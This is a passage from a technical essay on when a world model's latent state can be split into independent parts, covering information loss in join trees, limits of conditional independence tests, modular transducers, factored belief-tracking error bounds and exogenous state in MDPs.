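No other distribution Q that factors over the tree is closer to P than P_T is. The difference D(P‖Q) − D(P‖P_T) is the average of log₂(P_T/Q) under P. Because P_T and Q both factor over the tree, this logarithm is a sum of terms that each involve the columns of only one part. P and P_T assign the same probabilities within every part, so the logarithm's average is the same under P_T as under P. That average is D(P_T‖Q), which is never negative, so D(P‖Q) is at least D(P‖P_T).

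The theorem applies to any distribution over discrete latent states, even if the states are not equally likely. If a model's architecture forces its latent distribution to factor over a tree, then however it is trained, its average log-probability per state will be at least J bits lower than an unrestricted model could achieve.

J also shows where a split loses information. *Mining Approximate Acyclic Schemes from Relations* (Kenig, Mundra and colleagues, 2019) proves that if one adds the parts one at a time, moving outward along the tree, J is the sum of the conditional mutual informations between each new part and everything already there, given the columns they share. Take the nine-row table in which the box has a lid, and split it into contact and gripper, contact and box, and box and lid. Joining the box part to the gripper part adds 0.306 bits to J, and joining the lid part adds nothing.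 The engineer should therefore repair the contact variable and can leave the lid alone.

### From bits to spurious rows

When rows are equally likely, the number of bits lost limits how few spurious rows there can be. Write ρ for the number of spurious rows divided by the number of original rows. Kenig and Weinberger proved that

J ≤ log₂(1 + ρ), or equivalently ρ ≥ 2^J − 1.

To see why, suppose the original table has N rows, so the joined table has N(1 + ρ). Let Q be the uniform distribution over the joined table's rows. Splitting the joined table again in the same way loses nothing, so Q factors over the tree. Every original row has probability 1/N under P and 1/(N(1 + ρ)) under Q, so log₂(P/Q) is log₂(1 + ρ) for each of them, and D(P‖Q) has the same value. J is the smallest divergence from P to any distribution that factors over the tree, so J is at most log₂(1 + ρ).

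For the gripper table split on contact, J is 1/3 bit and ρ is also 1/3, so the bound becomes 0.333 ≤ log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415. The two sides differ because Q gives each of the eight joined rows probability 1/8, whereas P_T fits the "free" rows perfectly. From J alone, the bound gives ρ ≥ 0.26, or at least 1.56 spurious rows. Since rows are whole, there must be at least two, which is the true number.

Kenig and Weinberger also give a family of tables for which the two sides are equal. Each table has N rows and two columns, and no value repeats within a column. An example is a gripper that never lets go of the box and can be in any of 100 places. Splitting gripper from box with nothing shared turns 100 rows into 10,000, so ρ is 99. Either position determines the other, so J is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, which equals log₂(1 + ρ).

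The bound fails for unequal weights. The free gripper that hovers near the box loses 0.28 bits although ρ is zero.

There is no corresponding upper limit on ρ. J can be small when there are many spurious rows, even if all rows are equally likely. Suppose a workshop has a bench with 100 positions and a rack with 100 docks. When the gripper and box are on the bench, each can be at any position, which gives 10,000 states. When they are on the rack, they always share a dock, which gives 100 more. Splitting gripper from box with nothing shared gives 200 × 200 = 40,000 rows, so ρ is almost 3. But the rack accounts for fewer than 1% of the states, so J is only 0.15 bits. This split has less than half the J of the gripper table split on contact, but nine times the ρ. With 1,000 positions and 1,000 docks, J falls to 0.02 bits while ρ stays at about 3. If the number of docks instead grows as the number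 of bench positions to the power 1.5, for example, ρ grows without limit while J still goes to zero.

Kenig and Weinberger therefore studied typical tables instead. Their random-relation model draws a table's N rows at random, without repeats, from all possible combinations of values. For a two-part split, they proved that with high probability log₂(1 + ρ) is at most I(Y;Z|X) plus an error term. If each variable has d values, the error vanishes once N grows sufficiently faster than d². In their simulations where the two parts shared no variables, the mutual information approached log₂(1 + ρ) as the tables grew.

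The theorem applies to very large tables. For three variables with 100 values each, at 95% confidence, its conditions require more than 30 million rows, but only a million combinations exist. The possible states of a physical scene are also nothing like a random draw, as the docks example shows. An engineer who cares about impossible states should therefore count them rather than infer their number from J.

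This matters more when states have unequal probabilities. If the gripper is equally likely to be on either side, splitting on contact loses one bit times the probability of holding. A robot that holds the box 1% of the time loses only 0.01 bits, but the split still allows the same two impossible states, and they arise exactly when the robot is handling something. A loss averaged over states is therefore a poor guide to how the split will affect a planner that seeks out unusual ones.

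### Finding approximate splits in real tables

Exact splits are fragile. Deleting one row from Fagin's employee table broke its multivalued dependency, and real tables have missing rows and errors. Kenig and colleagues built a system called Maimon that searches a table for acyclic splits with J below a chosen threshold, ε.

The search is hard because a table with 30 columns has about 100 trillion possible two-way splits. Maimon can't rule out splits by sampling rows, because a multivalued dependency that holds in the whole table may not hold in part of it. For each pair of columns, it looks for the smallest sets of shared columns that separate the pair with an information loss of at most ε. Kenig and colleagues proved that these sets are enough, since the losses of the splits that use them bound the loss of every other split within the threshold. Maimon then combines compatible two-way splits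 into join trees. If each of a tree's m − 1 splits loses at most ε, the whole tree loses at most (m − 1)ε.

Choosing the shared variables determines a single finest split when dependencies are exact, but not when they are approximate. Kenig and colleagues show this with a table of two rows and three columns, in which all three columns are 0 in one row and 1 in the other. Separating any one column from the other two loses one bit of information, and separating all three loses two. With a threshold of one bit, there are therefore three equally good splits, and combining them would exceed the threshold. Two researchers could factor the same model differently, with the same tolerance and the same shared variables, without either making a mistake.

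Kenig and colleagues tested Maimon on 20 real tables, with between 108 and almost 4 million rows and between 7 and 45 columns. They first searched for exact dependencies, with a limit of five hours:

| Table | Columns | Rows | Time (seconds) | Dependencies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 13 | 108 | 3.8 | 60 |
| Hepatitis | 20 | 155 | 479 | 2,953 |
| Adult | 15 | 32,561 | 1,083 | 58 |
| Image | 12 | 777,676 | 3,747 | 151 |
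| Four Square | 15 | 973,516 | 17,017 | 105 |
| Census | 42 | 199,524 | over the limit | none |

Five tables hit the limit, although Maimon had already found dependencies in three of them. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rows but could grow exponentially with the number of columns. This is discouraging for latent states, which often have hundreds of variables.

The Nursery table gives the most detailed example. It lists 12,960 nursery school applications, with eight columns about the family and a ninth for the application's priority. The family columns contain every possible combination once, so they would separate completely on their own, but the full table has no exact split because the priority depends on them jointly. A computed column had the same effect on the "free" gripper rows. Kenig and colleagues found 415 approximate splits as they raised the threshold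 from 0 to 0.5 bits. One with J = 0.277 has four parts, stores 95.7% fewer table cells and adds 26.8% spurious rows, close to the 21% minimum that Kenig and Weinberger's bound gives for this J. Splitting the table into nine separate columns leaves only 32 cells to store, but joining them adds four spurious rows for every real one.

In the tables where Kenig and colleagues compared the two measures, splits with larger J generally had more spurious rows. Depending on the table, J could reach 0.1 to 0.3 bits before spurious rows reached 20%. So J can guide a search through splits of ordinary tables, though it gives no guarantee. Nobody seems to have run this kind of search on the latent states of a world model.

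### When small errors add up

The chase deduces new dependencies from known ones, but it assumes that the known ones hold exactly. If they are off by a small number of bits, the error in the conclusion might be small or large.

Some deductions are safe. The chain rule for conditional mutual information says that

I(Y;Z₁Z₂|X) = I(Y;Z₁|X) + I(Y;Z₂|XZ₁).

No term can be negative, so moving an existing column, Z₁, into the shared part never makes a two-way split lose more information. This is the approximate version of the rule that such a move never breaks a lossless split.

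Kenig and Suciu proved that if a set of multivalued and functional dependencies implies another such dependency when they all hold exactly, then the conclusion's error is at most n²/4 times the sum of the assumptions' errors, where n is the number of columns. When the conclusion is a functional dependency, the factor is 1. It is an open question whether 1 is always enough. For a state with 20 variables, the general factor is 100, so assumptions with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantee only that the conclusion's error is at most one bit. To get a useful guarantee from a long list of approximate rules, an engineer would therefore need to make the rules very accurate or measure the conclusion directly.

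The same work gives a simple way to check such deductions, because any that fails will fail on some table with only two rows. In the chase's counterexample to splitting on contact, the two rows were a grasp on the left and a grasp on the right.

The guarantee depends on each multivalued dependency mentioning every column. Kenig and Suciu adapt an example by Kaced and Romashchenko in which the assumptions leave some columns out. It has four variables, S, T, Y and Z, and four assumptions:

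- Y and Z are independent given S.
- Y and Z are independent given T.
- S and T are independent.
- T and Y are independent given Z.

If all four hold exactly, Y and Z must be independent. Now take this distribution, where q is small:

| S | T | Y | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ − q |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ − q |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | q |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | q |

Only the assumption about T and Y fails. With q = 0.01, it is off by 0.0003 bits, while Y and Z share 0.0098 bits, about 34 times as much. With q = 0.001, the ratio is about 350, and it keeps growing as q shrinks, so no fixed multiple of the assumptions' errors can bound the conclusion's error. Kenig and Suciu proved that the conclusion's error is always at most some multiple of the assumptions' errors plus a small fraction of the total entropy, though a smaller fraction may require a larger multiple.

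Li (2022) proved in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* that no algorithm can decide, for every list of conditional independences, whether the list implies another one. The theorem concerns variables that each have finitely many values, with no limit on how many. If a limit is known, the problem is decidable, as Li notes, and one is known for DreamerV3's discrete latent variables. The problem is also decidable when every independence mentions all the variables, the case that matches multivalued dependencies. A researcher who wants to reason about a factored model, and not just measure it, therefore has good reason to state its independences over the complete latent state.

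### Measuring dependence in continuous latent states

Everything so far assumes that the probabilities are known. In practice, a researcher has a sample of latent states and must judge from it whether Y and Z are independent given X. If X takes few values, the researcher can group the samples by X and test for independence within each group. But if X, the shared part, is made of ten variables with 32 values each, it has about 10¹⁵ possible values, so hardly any two samples would fall into the same group. Grouping also fails if X is continuous, because no two samples would have the same value of X.

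A conditional independence test gives a false positive when it reports dependence that isn't there. The test's level is the highest false positive rate it allows, often 5%, and its power is the rate at which it detects real dependence. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that, for continuous X and any sample size, a test that keeps its false positive rate to at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution with a density has at most 5% power against every dependent one. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. Tests of unconditional independence can limit false positives in this way and still have real power.

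*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Let Y and Z each be the thirtieth decimal digit of X plus separate random noise. They are independent given X, because X contains the digit they share. But unless a test looks at exactly that digit, Y and Z appear strongly related and X appears irrelevant. Shah and Peters' proof shows that every conditionally dependent distribution has a conditionally independent imitation of this kind. A test that keeps false alarms rare on all such imitations must therefore also miss the real dependence.

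A network could produce a milder version by storing the grasp place in the fine digits of a continuous variable. Splitting on that variable would then be lossless, although a test would probably indicate otherwise. The opposite mistake, calling a lossy split lossless, is more tempting because losslessness is the test's null hypothesis. A result of "no significant dependence" may mean only that the test was too weak to detect the dependence.

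Most tests in use have a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters require. For each conditionally independent distribution, the rate of false alarms falls to the chosen level as the sample grows, but the sample size needed can differ between distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no test of this kind can eventually detect every dependence, which researchers had hoped was possible. For any such test, some dependent distributions raise the alarm hardly more often than the false-alarm level, however large the sample. Sutherland also constructed a test that eventually detects any dependence above a chosen threshold and detects weaker dependence more often than it raises false alarms. This test suits near misses, where some loss is tolerable, although no single sample size is enough for all distributions.

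Stronger tests are possible if we assume that the distribution of Y and Z changes smoothly with X, or if we know the distribution of Y given X in advance. With a simulator, we can also set X to a chosen value, draw Y and Z many times, and run an ordinary independence test on the samples. The result applies only to the values of X we try.

Shah and Peters propose a practical test that uses regression to predict Y and Z separately from X, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if both predictions improve fast enough as the sample grows. Because it averages over X, it can miss dependence when a positive correlation in some states cancels a negative one in others. He et al. studied a more flexible family of tests based on kernels, which measure similarity between data points. They traced these tests' false alarms to errors in predicting Y and Z from X. Choosing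 the kernel for X well made the tests more sensitive but could also cause more false alarms. The quality of these predictions is therefore the first thing to check when someone reports such a test on a world model.

Estimating the number of shared bits is no easier than testing whether there are any. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that if a method gives a lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence for any distribution, its bound from N samples will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million samples, that is about 47 bits, so no such method can show that two halves of a latent state share hundreds of bits.

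Certifying a split requires an upper bound on the mutual information instead, and rare events prevent that too. As McAllester and Stratos note, an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in N samples. Suppose the gripper and box are independent except in such an event, when their positions match to many decimal places. Each further matching digit adds to the mutual information, without limit, but a set of N samples that misses the event shows no dependence.

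Estimates without guarantees can still be useful. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies, and the same method applies directly to splits. We can train one model to predict Z from X and another to predict Z from X and Y, then measure how many fewer bits the second uses to encode Z on new data. The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on which model falls further short of the best possible prediction.

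Abdelaleem (2025) found in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that neural estimators can be reliable when a few hidden variables account for all the dependence. On synthetic data with 500 dimensions, as few as 256 samples were enough. The gripper and the box meet this condition because the grasp place accounts for everything they share, but the sample would still have to include some grasps.

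## Does a split that holds now keep holding as the model runs?

The tests so far concern the latent state at a single moment, but a robot revises its belief at every time step. It first predicts the next state by applying the transition probabilities to its current belief, then corrects the prediction by weighting each state by how probable the new observation is in that state. A belief that starts as the product of separate beliefs about the gripper and the box can lose this form at either stage.

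### How an observation couples independent parts

Let the gripper's side and the box's side be two independent fair bits, with 0 for left and 1 for right. A sensor reports their XOR, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose it reports 0:

| Gripper | Box | Belief before | Belief after | Product of separate beliefs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
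| 1 | 0 | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |

Before the report, the two bits share no information. Afterwards, whether the report is 0 or 1, either bit determines the other, so they share one bit of information. But each bit on its own is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a robot that keeps only separate beliefs about each gains nothing from the sensor. A less reliable sensor couples the two more weakly. If 10% of its reports are wrong, they share 0.53 bits of information after a report.

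The XOR is the computed column that broke the exact split of the "free" gripper rows. Each new observation can add a column like this to the shared part.

A product belief stays a product if the observation's probability is also a product, with one factor depending only on the gripper and the other only on the box. A sensor that measures only the gripper meets this condition, as do two sensors with independent noise, one for each object. If every combination of gripper and box states was possible beforehand, the condition is also necessary.

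### How transitions couple parts

Prediction preserves a product belief if each part moves independently of the other. Suppose that a gripper told to go left ends up there with probability 0.9, and that vibration moves the box to the other side with probability 0.1. If the gripper starts on the right and the box on the left, both end up on the left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Writing down this product for every pair of starting and ending states gives a 4 × 4 matrix, the Kronecker product (⊗) of the gripper's 2 × 2 matrix and the box's. If G and B are the two small matrices and p and q the separate beliefs, then

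(G ⊗ B)(p ⊗ q) = Gp ⊗ Bq,

so the robot can update each belief with its own matrix. With 100 positions for each object, the large matrix has 100 million entries and the two small ones have 20,000 between them.

Rimella and Whiteley (2019), in *Exploiting locality in high-dimensional Factorial Hidden Markov models*, study systems of this kind, in which only the correction stage can couple the parts. But if a gripper can push a box, the box's next position depends on both objects, so prediction couples them too. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, give an example in which the variables have only a few connections, yet all the variables are correlated by the third time step, or within two steps if there is an observation. They say this happens early in any process unless its parts are completely independent.

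Separate beliefs can still give correct predictions about each part in some correlated systems. Pfeffer (2001), in *Sufficiency, Separability and Temporal Probabilistic Models*, proved that the separate distributions of A and E are enough to predict a third variable, V, exactly when

P(V|A,E) = w P₁(V|A) + (1 − w) P₂(V|E)

for some fixed w between 0 and 1. In other words, only one of A and E influences V on any occasion, although nobody need know which. Pfeffer's example is a weather map on which the air at each location arrives from one neighbouring location. If a prevailing wind affects the whole map, the forecaster must keep a joint belief about the wind and each location, which makes the wind the shared part.

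A pushed box does not meet this condition. Suppose the box moves exactly when it and the gripper are on the same side. A robot that knows they are together, but not on which side, should be certain that the box will move, but separate beliefs about their positions give a probability of ½. Even in the weather example, Pfeffer's method works only for prediction. An observation at one location should change the beliefs about correlated locations, but separate beliefs don't record the correlations needed to make that change. The exception is when the observed variable belongs to every part, like the wind.

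### Modules that communicate through observed signals

Parts can interact and still keep separate beliefs if the signals between them are observed. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method for splitting a world model. The method starts from an interface, which gives the probability of each output sequence given each input sequence. For a robot's environment, the inputs could be motor commands and the outputs camera images. An interface doesn't specify what happens inside the environment, so it suits the goal in *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) of testing an AI agent in a simulation that it cannot distinguish from the real environment.

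A transducer is a mechanism with a memory that generates an interface. Given an input u and a memory state m, it draws an output o and a next memory state m′ with probability T(o, m′|u, m). The memory state is a latent state in the sense used here. Boyd and colleagues proved that some transducer generates an interface exactly when later inputs do not affect earlier outputs. One half of the proof uses the complete history as the memory, so it is easy to find a transducer but difficult to find one with a small memory.

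Two transducers can form a larger one if the second receives the first one's output as well as the original input. For a given input and given outputs, let T₁ and T₂ be the matrices that update their memories. Boyd and colleagues showed that the combined matrix is

T₁(o₁|u) ⊗ T₂(o₂|u, o₁).

The second module depends on the first, but the combined matrix is still a Kronecker product because o₁ is known. A product belief about the two memories therefore remains a product. If o₁ is hidden, the robot must sum these matrices over every possible value of o₁. A sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, so the beliefs become coupled. The XOR sensor does not fit this form either, because its single output depends on both memories.

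Boyd and colleagues illustrate the idea with a solar-powered Mars rover:

| Module | Inputs | Memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | motor commands | position | camera image |
| Weather | none | weather state | illuminance |
| Power | motor commands, illuminance | battery state | voltage |

The weather affects the battery, but only through the illuminance, which the rover measures. A low voltage reading therefore changes its belief about the battery and not its belief about the weather. If the light meter broke, low voltage could mean either a weak battery or a dark sky, and the rover would need a joint belief about both. To put invented numbers on the saving, suppose there are 100 positions, 10 weather states and 20 battery levels. A joint belief has 20,000 entries and the three separate beliefs have 130. (The weather module is an exogenous part, of the kind that exogenous decision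 processes set apart from what the agent controls.)

### How to find the modules

Someone who has a trained model rather than a design has to recover the modules from the model's variables. Boyd and colleagues define a quantity, intransducibility, for testing whether a proposed set of inputs, outputs and memory variables forms a transducer. With U for inputs, O for outputs and M for memory, it is

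Σₜ I(M₍after t₎, O₍from t on₎ ; M₍before t₎, O₍before t₎, U₍before t₎ | Mₜ, U₍from t on₎).

Each term is the mutual information between the past and the future, conditioned on the present memory and the inputs still to come. Those inputs must be included because they may be correlated with past inputs for reasons unrelated to the module.

In a transducer, the past can affect later outputs only through the present memory, so every term is zero. A memory that leaves something out gives a positive value. In Pong, for example, if the proposed memory holds the ball's position but not its direction, earlier positions still help predict later ones. Boyd and colleagues' lemma is that intransducibility is zero exactly when the variables form a transducer. As written, the definition must also require that outputs and memory do not depend on later inputs. If the inputs are random and each output copies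 the next input, the past adds nothing once all the inputs are given. Intransducibility is then zero even with no memory, but no transducer could produce those outputs. With the added condition, zero means that the module needs only its present input and memory.

The algorithm for splitting a model starts with all the observed and latent variables in one group and removes a module at a time:

1. Find the smallest set of observed variables, with some latent variables as memory, that passes the test when the other observed variables serve as inputs. The latent variables left behind must also be able to generate the observed variables left behind, with no outside input.
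2. Remove this set as a module and place it before the modules already removed.
3. Repeat until no such set exists. What remains is "prime", meaning that the test cannot divide it further.

Each module in the resulting list can receive signals only from earlier ones. Boyd and colleagues work through the example of a rover that also has a heater and thermometers, one outside and one inside. They split off the navigation module first, because the camera image depends only on the motor commands and the position. They can't split off power or heating alone, because the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature and the heater depends on the battery, but they can split off the two together as one module. They split off the weather module next, which leaves only the commands.

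Boyd and colleagues assume the test results in this example instead of computing them, and their work contains no experiments. A real search would take a lot of computation. The rover's seven observed and four latent variables give about 2,000 candidate modules in the first round, and each added variable doubles that number. Each test involves probabilities over long histories and the statistical problem of showing that a conditional mutual information is exactly zero.

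The result may also not be unique, because several sets can tie for smallest. Suppose two light meters always show the same reading. A module can produce either reading by copying the other, so the weather's memory can end up attached to either meter. Both versions predict the data equally well.

Often the latent variables are unavailable. For this case, Boyd and colleagues define acausality:

Σₜ I(O₍before t₎ ; U₍from t on₎ | U₍before t₎).

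Acausality measures how much information past outputs give about future inputs beyond what past inputs give. If outputs respond only to inputs that have already arrived, acausality is zero and some transducer leads from U to O. A similar algorithm then sorts the observed variables into modules, and an engineer can train a model of each module separately. The test gives an order of influence but doesn't identify memory variables. It also doesn't settle the order for some pairs, such as the two identical light meters, which have zero acausality in both directions.

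Some modules may be unnecessary for a given task. During the Martian day, if power is plentiful and the reward depends only on reaching a destination, the rover's planner needs only the navigation module. At night the rover stands still and has to keep warm, so the planner can drop navigation but needs weather, power and heating. An engineer can drop a module without changing the predictions for the rest if the module sends them no signals, or if its signals are observed and it receives none from them.

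### Separate beliefs, and what feedback changes

The smallest memory that predicts an interface perfectly has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same predictions. These are causal states, and each corresponds to a belief about the future. Boyd and colleagues proved that if two modules each have this smallest memory, so does their combination. The pair of module states depends on the observed history in the same way as the state of the combined model, and each module can update its own half. (Shai and colleagues have tested whether transformers store beliefs in such separate parts.)

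The two modules may still store some of the same information. If one stores the last signal it sent and the next stores the last signal it received, the two memories always match. So even when each module's belief is correct, some pairs of module states may never occur.

These results cover feedforward networks, in which signals never return to a module they came from. An agent and its environment form a loop, because observations affect the next action. Suppose a sensor outputs a new random bit as its reading at every step, and the robot's next command copies it. The sensor is a transducer with no memory, but each reading determines the next command, which is the sensor's next input. The acausality from commands to readings is therefore one bit per step, and the test wrongly rejects the sensor. Boyd and colleagues' example comes close to this problem when the rover uses past voltage readings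 to decide on heating.

The loop between agent and environment does not by itself couple beliefs about their memories. Boyd and colleagues show that the probability of a sequence of actions and observations is the agent's interface multiplied by the environment's. Their derivation also implies that if the two memories start out independent, someone who has seen every action and observation can keep separate beliefs about them. The loop does, however, invalidate the test for finding the modules.

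Ehrlich and colleagues extended the theory to loops by proving that, for any joint process over two sequences, some pair of transducers in a feedback loop generates it. Since such a pair exists for every process, however entangled, its existence is no evidence that the world has two separate mechanisms. A useful split must meet a further requirement, such as that the transducers have small memories.

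### Forcing a belief to stay factored

If exact separate beliefs are impossible, a robot can keep approximate ones. In Boyen and Koller's method, the robot predicts and corrects as usual, which couples the parts. It then discards the associations between them by replacing the result with the product of the separate beliefs, and starts the next step from there. This product is the closest distribution in which the parts are independent. World models in Dreamer's family do something similar when they draw each latent variable separately, as Micheli and colleagues noted. But Boyen and Koller's theorem does not directly cover these models, because the models sample one state at a time and their recurrent state can carry some of the association forward.

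A small error at every step can add up. Boyen and Koller showed that randomness in the transitions counters this by shrinking old errors. They measure the error by the KL divergence from the true belief to the approximate one, and how fast it shrinks depends on the mixing rate, γ. This is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two starting states, where the overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If a box changes sides with probability 0.1, the next-state probabilities for left and right are (0.9, 0.1) from the left and (0.1, 0.9) from the right, so γ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

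Boyen and Koller proved that one transition reduces the divergence to at most 1 − γ times its previous value. Their proof splits the transition into two stages. In the first, the process jumps to a special state with probability γ, wherever it started, and otherwise stays where it is. Both the true and approximate beliefs then give the special state probability γ and distribute the remaining 1 − γ as before, so the divergence is exactly 1 − γ times what it was. The second stage moves the process to its actual next state with the same transition probabilities under both beliefs, which can't increase the divergence. The overlap between starting states makes this two-stage construction possible.

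Correcting for an observation doesn't increase the divergence on average, although a surprising observation can. Suppose that each replacement by a product adds at most ε to the divergence. The expected error is then at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ,

however long the robot runs. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.05 bits. The robot can't measure ε directly, since it does not know the true belief. It can guarantee a value by checking that the replacement never divides any state's probability by more than 2^ε.

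Suppose the robot in the XOR example learns the XOR of the two bits once and discards it, which loses one bit of information, and each of the two bits then flips with probability 0.1 per step. The error falls to 0.32 bits after one step and 0.12 after two, faster than the theorem guarantees (at most 0.8 and 0.64). If the sensor instead reports the XOR at every step, the robot discards one bit each time and its error stays at one bit. That is within the bound of 1/0.2 = 5 bits, even though the robot loses all the information the sensor provides.

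### When the bound is useful

A system with many parts can have a very low mixing rate even if each part mixes quickly. Twenty bits that each flip with probability 0.1 have a joint mixing rate of at most about 0.0001, because two states that differ in every bit are unlikely to lead to the same next state. Boyen and Koller found that if the approximate belief is a product and the parts evolve independently, the error shrinks at the mixing rate of the slowest part, here 0.2, rather than the joint rate. This holds even if the true belief is correlated.

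For parts that interact, they proved a rate of (γ/r)^q, where γ is the slowest part's mixing rate, each part depends on at most r parts, and each part influences at most q. With γ = 0.2 and r = q = 2, the rate is 0.01. If each part influences three parts instead of two, the rate falls to 0.001 and the error bound becomes ten times larger. The bound grows because more parts then carry information about each part's old value.

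The bound disappears when nothing mixes (γ = 0), because old information never stops mattering. For example, suppose there are twenty boxes that never move, each on the left or the right, and a camera that shows at each step whether two neighbouring boxes are on the same side. After 19 observations, one for each neighbouring pair, only two arrangements are still possible. But the separate belief about each box is still at ½, so the error has grown by one bit per step, to 19 bits.

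Boyen and Koller tested the method on a model of freeway traffic with ten variables in its belief state. They compared three ways of grouping the variables, with errors in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits):

| Group sizes | Average error | Guaranteed mixing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.0006 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3, 2, 4, 1 | 0.015 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3, 3, 4 | 0.13 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The first grouping follows the two weakly connected halves of the model, and the second divides those halves further. The third ignores the connections, and its error is about 200 times that of the first. With two groups of five, the method ran 15 times as fast as exact updating, and the error did not grow over 1,000 steps. The guarantee is far too weak to explain this, since at a mixing rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, even an ε of a millionth of a nat allows an error of 25 nats. The theory was more useful for choosing a grouping than for predicting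 the size of the error.

Boyen and Koller also tried overlapping groups, in a model of a water purification plant with eight variables, A to H. Separate groups AB, CDEF and GH gave an average error of 0.006. Overlapping groups ABCDE, CDEFG and GH reduced it to 0.0015, but the speedup over exact updating fell from 31-fold to 13-fold. The overlapping groups form a join tree, with CDE and G as the shared parts, so the belief can keep associations that pass through those variables. Boyen and Koller's theorem requires fully independent groups, so it does not cover this more accurate version.

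Later work has tried to bound the error in each part rather than in the whole belief. The difference matters in large systems. If a thousand separate pairs of variables each lose 0.01 bits, the total error is 10 bits, even though the belief about any one variable may be excellent. Rebeschini and van Handel (2015), in *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?*, proved a bound on local error that doesn't grow with time or the number of variables. The bound requires correlations to fade with distance. In their setting, each sensor measures one part, so only transitions couple the parts.

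Rimella and Whiteley proved a similar bound for the opposite case, in which only the observations link the parts. Their method updates each part using nearby sensors and ignores distant ones. The bound requires transitions that are random enough and sensors that are not too informative. Their simulated example, a chain of bits with sensors that measure the sum of two neighbours, did not meet these requirements, but the error still fell exponentially as they included more distant sensors, and it did not grow with the length of the chain.

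Boyen and Koller found that observations usually reduced the error, and on average a precise sensor does correct a wrong belief. In the worst case, however, an informative sensor can make the error larger. If the model has the probability of a rare state slightly wrong and the sensor then points to that state, Bayes' rule can magnify the error. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) accordingly gives sufficiently noisy observations and transitions that mix as two possible sources of forgetting.

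The transition probabilities of a learned world model are also slightly wrong, which adds another error at every step. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1 as a sufficient condition for keeping such errors under control. Here κ_P is the overlap between next-state distributions, like Boyen and Koller's γ, and κ_Φ is the overlap between the observations that different states produce. With κ_P = 0.2, κ_Φ would have to exceed 0.91, so the sensor could hardly distinguish between states. The condition is not necessary, and many systems that violate it may be stable, but it guarantees little for a robot with good sensors and predictable surroundings.

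Even a reliable bound on the belief error would not determine how good the robot's decisions are. Poupart and Boutilier (2000) point out in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* that a large error can be harmless and a very small one can have severe consequences. Suppose a robot has two brakes that each fail 1% of the time, always together. Tracking the brakes separately loses only 0.08 bits of information, but it puts the chance of both failing at 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Poupart and Boutilier therefore use the value function, which gives the expected reward for each belief, to decide which associations to drop.

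## When can the agent's part be separated from the environment's part?

The weather module of the Mars rover affects the rover but takes no input from it. This part of the state is exogenous, which means the agent's actions do not affect how it evolves. The rest of the state is controllable.

The theory of this split uses Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, an agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. The agent seeks a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. Later rewards are often discounted by a factor γ per step.

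Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define the split by a factored transition. Let w be the exogenous part (the weather, say), c the controllable part and a the action, with primes for the next step. Then

P(c′, w′ | c, w, a) = P(w′ | w) P(c′ | c, w, a).

The first factor contains neither c nor a, so I(w′; c,a | w) = 0. Once the current weather is known, the robot's state and action give no information about the next weather. The formula also makes c′ and w′ independent given c, w and a. By the chain rule, the two conditions together amount to

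I(w′; c,a,c′ | w) = 0,

which is the condition for a lossless two-part split of a table of transitions. One piece holds the current and next weather, the other holds the current weather and everything about the robot, and the shared part is the current weather. With 10 weather states, 100 robot positions and 4 actions, the full transition table has 4 million entries, and the two pieces have 100 and 400,000.

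### Rewards that the agent can ignore

Suppose the reward is a sum, R_w(w) + R_c(c,w,a), in which the first term depends only on the exogenous part. For example, a warehouse might earn money from solar panels on its roof and from boxes that a robot moves. Let V(c,w;h) be the best expected total with h steps left. The Bellman equation computes it from the value one step later:

V(c,w;h) = R_w(w) + max over a of { R_c(c,w,a) + γ E[V(c′,w′;h−1)] }

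Dietterich and colleagues proved that V is the sum of two values with separate equations:

V_w(w;h) = R_w(w) + γ E[V_w(w′;h−1)]

V_c(c,w;h) = max over a of { R_c(c,w,a) + γ E[V_c(c′,w′;h−1)] }

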